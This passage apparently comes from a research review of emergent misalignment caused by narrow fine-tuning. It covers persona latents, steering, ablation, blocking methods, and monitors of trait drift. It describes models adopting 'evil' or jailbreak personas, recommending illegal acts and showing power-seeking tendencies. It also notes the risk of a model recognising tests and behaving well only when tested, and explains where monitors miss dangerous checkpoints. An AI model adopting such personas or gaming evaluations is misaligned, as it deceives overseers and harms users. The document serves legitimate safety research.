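| The unit changes when the behaviour does | The two may be connected |
| Undoing the change in the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour | The fine-tuned model depends on the change |
| Imposing the change on the original model produces the behaviour | The change is enough by itself |
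| Blocking the change during training prevents the behaviour | Training relies on the change to produce the behaviour |

Each effect also has to be larger than that of a matched control, in which researchers make the same change to random units of similar size and firing rate. Almost any large disturbance alters a model's output, so an effect is little evidence for the role of the chosen units if random units produce it too.

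Undoing and imposing a change can give different answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that a unit is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a particular context. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises a model's rate of bad answers from 1% to 41%. Ablating one unit in the fine-tuned model lowers the rate to 21%, and steering the original model with the same unit raises it to 9%. As shares of the 40-point rise, the two effects are

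$$\frac{41-21}{41-1}=50\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{9-1}{41-1}=20\%$$

The unit is therefore a partial cause. The other changes alone raise the rate by 20 points, the unit alone raises it by 8, and the remaining 12 points appear only when both are present. If ablating a random unit also lowered the rate from 41% to 37%, then 4 of the 20 points lost by ablating this unit would probably come from the disturbance of ablation itself.

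This calculation assumes that ablation returns the unit to its original level and that steering raises it by the same amount as fine-tuning did. But researchers usually set the unit to zero, which also removes whatever it did before fine-tuning, and they steer as strongly as they can without making the output incoherent.

Ablation can also miss a real cause. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that assistants adopt, reports that removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour linked to it, because other latents carried the same concept. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that their planted backdoor survived when they removed one latent but not when they removed a group. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

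But steering can push activations to values the model never produces on its own. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracted a base model's activations from a fine-tuned model's on the same prompts and steered with directions taken from the difference. This caused broad misalignment, which rose with steering strength at first and then fell as the output became incoherent. A steering result therefore depends heavily on the strength chosen. It also shows only that the model can respond to a direction, as base models did when Kassem and colleagues steered them into false beliefs.

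### The toxic persona latent

The best-known case is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by researchers at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining data. They then gave the model 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers, both before and after fine-tuning it on wrong advice or insecure code.

The researchers measured how much each latent's average activation rose in nine models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers. They ranked the latents by their mean rise across the nine models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the ones that produced the most misalignment. Finally, they adjusted the strength separately for each remaining latent, allowing at most 10% of the answers to be incoherent. This left ten latents, each numbered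 by its place in the original ranking.

Latent 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it responds most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that have the model play a persona. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcastic characters in fiction.

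Adding latent 10's decoder vector at every token made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Steering with the other nine latents could also induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones.

Steering with different latents produced different bad behaviours. Latent 10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while a latent for satire caused factual errors. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice, and they had higher activations on the latent for sarcasm in fiction. No single latent produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model, which suggests that each latent is a partial cause.

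The researchers propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including bad ones. In their account, fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the bad personas because they make such answers more likely, which lowers the training loss. The model then also shows the other behaviour of those personas. Some reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought. This fits the explanation, although what a model writes about itself is weak evidence of how it works.

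The ranking also shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Nine latents rose more than latent 10, but none of them were among the ten that best controlled misalignment.

These experiments show that the latents can control the behaviour, but they don't measure how much of the fine-tuning effect passes through them. Subtracting a toxic direction might make a model behave better even if its misalignment came from somewhere else. A closer test would reset latent 10 in the fine-tuned model to the value it has in GPT-4o on the same text. The researchers also chose the ten latents by their effects on the same 44 prompts, so the reported effects may be somewhat inflated, though the latents worked across several fine-tuned models, which is reassuring.

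### Comparing harmful and harmless fine-tuning

A comparison with the original model mixes the effects of bad advice with those of the subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, separated them by fine-tuning two copies of each model. One copy learned from subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and the other from good answers in the same field. For each latent $i$, they calculated

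$$\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{\text{misaligned}}-\bar a_i^{\text{aligned}}$$

where $\bar a_i$ is its average activation over the same kind of prompts as in the OpenAI study. If a latent for medicines rises equally in both copies, the difference is zero. If a latent for mockery averages 0.4 in the misaligned copy and 0.1 in the aligned one, the difference is 0.3.

They did this for four open models, using existing SAEs. Between 7% and 27% of the latents changed at all under either kind of fine-tuning, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Any change above zero counts, and a latent that never fires on the prompts can't change, so these percentages may mostly reflect how many latents the prompts activate.

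Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell the most had no clear connection to alignment, and many concerned the structure of a prompt or conversation. But in all four models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, while latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

Vetter and colleagues picked 126 candidates by reading descriptions of the latents, and steered the aligned copies with them. Of these, 25 produced misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. The table compares the best latent in each model with the highest rate that fine-tuning produced in any of the three fields:

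| Model | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning | Misaligned answers with one latent steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

For Llama and Qwen, the table uses the fine-tuning rates from the paper's detailed results. The paper's summary gives lower rates, 22.9% and 24.6%. The 62.1% comes from a latent for "uncensored" or "evil" jailbreak personas, similar to latent 10 in GPT-4o. The researchers steered this latent strongly enough to exceed the fine-tuning effect, so the figure can't mean that the latent explains more than all of that effect.

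The random control was demanding because its 50 latents per model came from the same 200 that had risen most, so they too had changed with the behaviour. Steering with them at their best strengths produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen candidates. The control covered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, but not Gemma 3, which had the most striking result. As in GPT-4o, the size of a candidate's shift did not predict how well it steered the model.

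Steering also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Subtracting a latent for megalomaniacal declarations brought Gemma 2's misalignment rate close to 1%. Raising latents that fine-tuning had suppressed worked about as well. In Llama after the medical training, for example, raising a latent for statements about the assistant's role lowered misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But steering with the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across the three fields. So a latent can be enough to produce misalignment in one copy of a model without sustaining it in another.

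To find out where these latents come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 latents that could induce misalignment. The top documents often concerned villains, domination or abuse. Those for the sarcasm-related latents varied widely in subject but shared a mocking tone. The models' pretraining data is not public, and strong activation doesn't show that a document helped to form the latent, so the method can identify only a likely kind of source.

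Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on these documents, which tested whether a rise in a latent is enough to cause misalignment. After training on a latent's top 1,000 documents, the latent rose in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Many of their answers looked like web pages, so the training may have damaged the models too much for misalignment to show. Cleaning up the documents and adding suitable questions did not solve this. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

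The results changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with incoherence below 10%. The figure was 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents at the same learning rate, so the content mattered as well as the format. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. If so, the important change may be in when the model uses the latent.

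It is unclear whether the text has to come from a language model. In their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow data. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. People wrote these answers, but the answers were already paired with questions, so the result suggests that the question-and-answer format matters more than machine-written phrasing. The two studies used different models and subjects, so the comparison is not conclusive.

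### Blocking the change during training

Steering can't show whether training needs a latent to produce misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by penalising changes in selected latents during fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and looked for latents that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They chose 20 from one layer and started again from the original model with a new loss:

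$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\lambda\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k-z_k^{\text{base}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is a latent's activation in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original model on the same token. The penalty is averaged over the tokens of the training answers. $K^+$ contains the latents that rose with misalignment, and $K^-$ those that fell. If a latent in $K^+$ has a value of 2 in the original model and 5 in the model being trained, it adds $9\lambda$ to the loss, but if its value drops to 1, it adds nothing.

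Without the penalty, misaligned answers on a separate set of prompts rose from 0% to 40%. They rose to 21% with $\lambda$ at 1,000 and to only 2.8% with $\lambda$ at 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing all the layers above the blocked one gave a better result, with 3% of answers misaligned and incoherence near its original level.

Blocking the 20 latents found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when the model trained on other subjects. Across six domains, it reduced misalignment by up to 95% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. At a setting that gave a 93% reduction, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task, giving bad advice, fell by about 4%. The models therefore still learned the narrow behaviour but mostly did not generalise it. Blocking random latents, or those that had changed most, reduced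 misalignment much less or not at all, so the benefit came from blocking these particular latents rather than from the penalty in general.

However, the misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations:

- The latents' meanings had changed, so the penalty no longer applied to the right concept.
- The model had found other directions in the same layer or earlier ones.
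- Later layers, which the penalty didn't constrain, had learned to produce the behaviour by themselves.

Their evidence favours the explanation that misalignment returned through other directions. It returned even with the later layers frozen, so it didn't depend on changes there. Replacing the blocked layer's whole activation with the original model's at every generated token removed the misalignment. A new search of that layer found other latents that could steer the behaviour, and blocking these along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower. The evidence against a change in the latents' meaning is weaker. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, but that doesn't show that each latent kept its meaning.

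The 20 latents were therefore necessary for most of the misalignment that one epoch of training produced, but the model could still become misaligned without them. Whether a unit is necessary depends on how long the model trains and what alternatives it has. The return of the behaviour doesn't mean that the latents were unimportant in the original run, because a model that can't use them may learn to produce the same behaviour another way.

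Interfering with a direction during training can also increase the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt ran several of these tests on Qwen2.5 models. Ablating the persona direction in one fine-tuned model cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding a persona direction to another model, which shared only its pretraining with the source, produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But when they steered a model away from the direction while it trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random directions caused no such rise, and the result held for three training seeds.

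Drake and Eberstadt think that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut for learning a task with hidden harm, such as insecure code, and can make things worse when the harm is open and the solution is spread across the model. Another possible explanation is that the model learns to compensate for the steering. Suppose the training task favours a reading of 5 along the direction, and steering subtracts 3. The model must then learn to produce 8, and the full 8 appears once the steering stops. BLOCK-EM avoids this because it penalises the change instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Running both methods on the same model and data, and evaluating with the steering on and off, would help distinguish these explanations.

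### More than one group can cause the same effect

The latents that took over in BLOCK-EM are an example of a wider problem. When researchers find a group of units that changes a behaviour, a different group may change it too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this on questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only for the country. In three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France" instead of "Paris", on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

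A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Changing the model's preferred answer rarely required the full group, and on some questions one neuron was enough. On 17 of the 28 questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. So even when one group of neurons causes a behaviour, other groups may cause it too, including groups within the set the researchers selected.

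Zeroing a group of neurons can affect behaviour more than zeroing random neurons, even if the group doesn't carry the relevant information. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that helped it answer multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model was relying on a constant signal from them rather than on information specific to the question.

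The same mistake is possible with fine-tuned models. If a unit has a value of 2.5 both before and after fine-tuning, setting it to zero may disrupt a new behaviour even though the unit never changed. Replacing its activation with the original model's value on the same text would correctly show no effect. This replacement is a better test of whether a change in the unit matters, and it can be run alongside the random control.

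### Changes outside the dictionary

Tests on latents can also miss causes that the SAE doesn't represent. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* checks for such missing information by trying to detect which documents a model was fine-tuned on. The researchers split each activation into the part that an SAE reconstructs and the residual it leaves out, then trained a detector on each. In Pythia models, detection was weaker with the reconstruction than with the full activations, and the residual recovered much of the lost signal. In ten combinations of models and SAEs from six architecture families, the residual was more informative than the reconstruction. Differences in document length, activation size and word counts did not explain the result.

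A method that edits only latents would leave this information in place. Like a successful probe, the finding doesn't show that the model uses the information. But Minder and colleagues' work on chat models showed that what a dictionary leaves out, the residual, can still affect the output. If removing every suspected latent leaves half of a behaviour, the remaining half may come from the residual. Researchers could check by restoring the original model's residual while leaving the latents as they are.

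### Causes that disappear during training

Most of these tests use the final model, but its units may not be the ones that caused its behaviour earlier in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a clear example in pretraining. Their test sentence introduces Mary and John, mentions John again as he hands someone a drink, and stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models go through a period when they give the repeated name, "John", a higher probability. In Pythia-160M, accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the model's overall loss kept improving.

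Dahiya and Blondin looked for the cause in attention heads, which are larger components than concept units. At the low point, a set of heads copied the repeated name towards the output. Replacing their output with its average on prompts without a repeated name improved the preference for the correct name in all four models tested. Changing only the name that these heads read at its first mention made them promote the new name instead, which confirms that they copied a name rather than always promoting "John".

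In the final Pythia-160M, the most important head suppresses the repeated name instead of copying it. It directs 93% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John". At the low point it directed less than 1% there, so it could have contributed little to the model's errors. Someone who studied only the final model would find the suppression but miss the copying that caused the early failure.

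To test whether this head's development could explain the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted its final weights into the early checkpoint and changed nothing else. Accuracy in Pythia-160M rose from 32% to 69%. If $d$ is the score of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, the share of the total improvement that the transplant recovered was

$$\frac{d_{\text{transplant}}-d_{\text{early}}}{d_{\text{final}}-d_{\text{early}}}=\frac{0.849-(-0.753)}{3.790-(-0.753)}\approx 35\%$$

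The figures were 68% for Pythia-410M and 41% for Pythia-1B. The head caused part of the recovery in all three models, and other changes caused the rest.

A component's effect can even reverse during training. Disrupting the model's activations at the second "John" helped Pythia-160M at its low point and badly hurt it at the end of training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which two attention heads helped with a task early in training, but removing either one later in training improved performance. Wilam's removal of old carriers from the final model therefore can't show how much the model relied on them earlier. To explain a change in behaviour at a particular point in training, researchers need to intervene on checkpoints from that period.

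## Can tracking units warn of an unwanted shift?

Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned while its training loss looks normal. If certain units reliably changed when this happened, a team could check them at every checkpoint and stop training in time. The units wouldn't have to cause the misalignment, only change along with it. One recent monitor of this kind detected 98% of the misaligned checkpoints in a test on four small models. However, it usually detected the misbehaviour when it appeared rather than before, and it works reliably only after calibration on examples of dangerous fine-tuning.

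A useful warning has to meet four conditions. It should come before the behaviour changes, or at the latest at the same checkpoint, so the team can return to the previous checkpoint. It should not go off during harmless fine-tuning, which also changes many units. It should work on data and models not used to build it. And it should outperform signals that are easier to obtain, such as the training loss, while taking less work than a direct test of the model's behaviour.

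### From one direction to seven

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the forerunner of this monitor. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait, such as evil. To find it, researchers have the model answer questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be evil and to be helpful, and subtract the average activation under one instruction from the average under the other. They can then measure how far fine-tuning moves the model's activations along this direction.

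Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they prepared five instructions that express it and five that contradict it. They paired every instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activations just before the reply, which gave 150 activations on each side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

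$$d_t=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert\bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert}$$

All seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed. Every 10 training steps, Nghiem and colleagues ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. They then measured how far this average had moved along each direction since the start. If $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$, the reading for trait $t$ is

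$$\Delta_t^{(k)}=\frac{(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\lVert\bar h^{(0)}\rVert}$$

The seven readings form the drift vector. Dividing each shift by the length of the original average makes the readings comparable across models with very different activation sizes. For example, if the original average has length 100 and training moves it by −12 along harmlessness and +5 along power-seeking, those two readings are −0.12 and 0.05.

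A regressor converts the drift vector into a predicted misalignment rate. The most accurate was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues trained one for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The calibration examples came from LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complies with harmful requests.

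They measured the actual rate by having every checkpoint answer 72 open-ended questions and using GPT-4o to grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned, meaning at least five misaligned answers if all 72 were gradable. The monitor raises an alarm when its predicted rate exceeds 6%.

The test used three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. Its 36 runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms at 5 of the 251 safe checkpoints (2.0%).

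The false-alarm rate comes from a fairly easy test. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from training on number sequences, which made none of the models misaligned and moved the activations only slightly. None of these checkpoints produced a false alarm. The other 95 came from runs that became dangerous, and all five false alarms occurred in these runs before the misalignment appeared.

### Cheaper signals and other units

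Nghiem and colleagues compared the monitor with several alternatives on the same checkpoints. They tried three types of regressor for most signals, and the table shows two of the results for SAE latents. AUC is the chance that a dangerous checkpoint ranks above a safe one.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
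| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE latents, linear regressor | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE latents, boosted trees | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The internal readings contain information that the training loss lacks. The choice of directions also matters. The same kind of regressor missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints on average when it used seven random directions, and 36.9% when it used seven directions for other concepts, such as humour and formality.

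A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift between calibration runs. Movement along it roughly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. But checking only the position on this axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. For example, two Llama runs had moved almost equally far along it, yet one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two runs did differ in their full sets of seven readings.

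A change in the honesty reading helps to identify a misaligned model, but it doesn't show that the model has become dishonest. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 29%. The most useful traits also varied between models. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the seven readings together instead of treating each as a measure of its trait.

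The poor result for SAE latents is weak evidence against monitoring them. Each SAE had only 256 latents, for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and took a few seconds to train. By comparison, the persona latents in GPT-4o came from a dictionary of 2.1 million latents.

Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over all prompts and then encoded the average, which can hide a latent that fires rarely. Suppose a latent fires only when its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If its input is 5 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, its average output is 0.4. But its average input is 0.5, which is below 1, so encoding the average gives 0.

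Boosted trees ranked the checkpoints almost as well from SAE latents as from trait directions. This suggests that the many misses with SAE latents occurred because the predicted rates were too low for the 6% threshold, not because the latents lacked the information. A full-sized SAE with its own threshold might do much better, although a frozen SAE could become outdated as the model changes.

### When the alarm comes

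Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. In four of these, the alarm came before the misalignment rate passed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The alarm was therefore on time in 20 of the 24 runs, but rarely early. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero.

Even the four early alarms may be partly due to chance. If a model's true misalignment rate is 6%, the rate measured from 72 answers has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so it can easily cross the threshold one checkpoint too early or too late. We would expect equal numbers of early and late alarms from a monitor that detects misalignment as it appears, with some noise in the timing. Llama may be an exception on risky financial advice, where the alarm came 10 steps early on average.

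An alarm at the same checkpoint as the shift is still useful if the team has saved the previous checkpoint. It is less useful when the model acts during training, for example by using tools, because the harm may come before anyone can respond. For earlier warning, a team would have to predict the effects of training before it starts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this with a transferability score calculated from worked examples, but the score predicts how much accuracy will change, not whether a model will become misaligned.

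### Harmless fine-tuning

A monitor could appear to work only because harmful training moves the activations more than harmless training does. To test for this, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each model on the same prompts about extreme sports. One copy learned from answers that encouraged recklessness, and the other from safety-conscious answers written by GPT-4o.

The reckless copies ended with misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while the others stayed below 0.5%. In Llama, the harmless training moved the seven readings 72% as far as the harmful training did, but the monitor's predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Over all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and raised false alarms at 2 of the 216 safe ones.

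This is better evidence that the monitor can distinguish harmful from harmless fine-tuning than the main test provides. The result is weaker for Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints but accounted for four of the six misses. All six missed checkpoints were mild cases, with actual rates between 6% and 8.4%.

### New data, models and training methods

The monitor transferred well to the new datasets, but these contained financial advice and subtle misinformation, which resemble the bad medical advice in its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues left medical advice out of the calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

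A further test suggests that the monitor needs enough dangerous examples for calibration, but not necessarily on the same subject as the runs it monitors. When calibrated without any of the harmful-advice datasets but with the reckless sports answers added, it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Removing the sports answers raised the miss rate to 68%. Three of the four models then had almost no dangerous checkpoints in their calibration data, but Mistral still had 65, and the monitor missed only 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints.

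Other changes also affected the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Reworded instructions for finding the trait directions | 8.8% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% |
| Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% |
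| The same Qwen2.5, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% |
| A model that was already misaligned at the start | 100% |

Full fine-tuning moved the readings in nearly the same overall direction as LoRA on the harmful datasets. This doesn't contradict the opposite movements that Drake and Eberstadt found in Qwen2.5, because one direction can reverse while most of the drift agrees. But the readings levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, whereas under LoRA they kept growing for about 60, so the monitor predicted misalignment rates that were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% reduced the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at the actual misalignment rates, which a team using the monitor would not have.

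Over long training, harmless drift also builds up and can set off false alarms. In runs with 5,000 examples of general instructions, an alarm based only on the main axis of drift went off at about 69% of checkpoints, although the models stayed aligned. Nghiem and colleagues added the training step to the regressor's inputs and a long harmless run to the calibration. False alarms fell to zero in three models and 2.8% in the fourth, and the monitor flagged every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice.

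The monitor's failure on models that start out misaligned is harder to fix. The monitor measures change from the starting point, so its readings stay close to zero when a misaligned model barely changes. Recalibration did not produce a good balance between misses and false alarms at the 6% threshold. A team that fine-tunes someone else's model would therefore have to test that model's behaviour before fine-tuning it.

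### How often an alarm would be right

Nearly half the checkpoints in the main test were dangerous, which is probably far more than in ordinary fine-tuning. This affects how much one should trust an alarm. If $p$ is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, $s$ the share of these that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

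The table applies the rates from the main test to 10,000 checkpoints:

| | 46% dangerous, as in the test | 1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints | 4,637 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,551 | 98 |
| False alarms | 107 | 197 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 98% | 33% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but when dangerous checkpoints are rare, about two in three alarms are false. That share is uncertain because it depends on a handful of false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues give an interval of 0.4% to 4.4% for the false-alarm rate, so if 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, between 18% and 71% of alarms would be right. For the persona vector, which has a false-alarm rate of 25.5%, about 4% would be right.

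A team would also want to know what share of harmless runs would set off at least one alarm. None of the 12 runs on number sequences did. Even if these runs were independent, zero out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

An alarm that is right a third of the time can still save work if it only triggers a behavioural test. In the second column, the team would test 295 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and find 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. But calibration took 12 fine-tuning runs and behavioural tests of 156 checkpoints for each model. A team that plans only a few runs would do less work by testing every checkpoint. The monitor makes more sense for a company that fine-tunes the same model hundreds of times.

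### Testing behaviour instead

Behavioural tests don't require access to a model's activations, but they need a noise floor as much as internal measurements do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, provides one by sampling every model twice on the same questions. The main set has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, which test whether a model declines resources or powers its task doesn't require. Another language model classifies the answers.

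Two samples of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and settings. Most of the noise came from the tested models' randomness, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better classifier.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varied the share that were harmful, and tested the model with and without reasoning before it answered. Kaplan also took internal readings with code published by Nghiem and colleagues. The first two rows below give the change in aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last row gives the shift in the internal reading for power-seeking as a share of the shift at 100% harmful advice.

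| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. The internal reading showed a large shift well before that, which is the best evidence so far that an internal signal can reveal a problem an ordinary behavioural test misses. But the behavioural test also revealed the problem when reasoning was switched off. Both methods gave clear results at 50% harmful advice, but neither did at 25%. At that level, the behavioural change was smaller than the 8 points the test could reliably detect, and the internal reading of 20% was little more than the 16% difference between two training runs with different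 random seeds. In this experiment, the internal reading therefore gave no earlier warning than a behavioural test with reasoning off.

The internal readings also responded strongly to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading, although it did not make the model more self-interested. Harmful advice moved the reading about 50% further, for example from 0 to 3 instead of from 0 to 2. Someone who saw only a reading of 2 could easily mistake a harmless model for a dangerous one. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing each fine-tuned model with a copy trained on similar but harmless data.

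This problem affects individual readings more than the full monitor. Unlike Kaplan, Nghiem and colleagues used a regressor to combine all seven readings, and they could distinguish harmful from harmless training on extreme sports. The power-seeking direction alone is a poor basis for an alarm, even though its name makes it seem a natural choice.

Internal monitoring would be most valuable for a model that recognises tests and deliberately behaves well in them. Neither study tested such a model. Language models rated Kaplan's questions as test-like, but there was no less drift on the more test-like questions than on the others.

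### Testing at intermediate checkpoints

If misalignment appears late, a team may be able to avoid it by testing several checkpoints and keeping an earlier one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried this with 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two copies of each, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared the copies' alignment every few steps on 240 prompts.

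Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. For each of the seven runs across all models that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint where the insecure copy was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. By that checkpoint, the insecure copies had reached on average 93% of their final skill at writing insecure code, and five of the seven had reached at least 90%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the skill had reached 93% by step 8 of 40, just before alignment fell sharply.

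These results support testing during training, but they don't show that the chosen checkpoints were safe. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, and choosing the last checkpoint that passes makes it more likely that the checkpoint passed by luck. Retesting the chosen checkpoint with new prompts would address this. Researchers should also report how large a change could still be present, as Kaplan does for null results.

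Early stopping did not work for models trained on harmful medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of the task skill without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because reckless medical advice is closely related to the questions about harm and safety in their test. The same may apply to the advice datasets in the monitor's test. If so, an alarm would be a reason to change the training data rather than go back to an earlier checkpoint, which would also lose most of what the model had learned.

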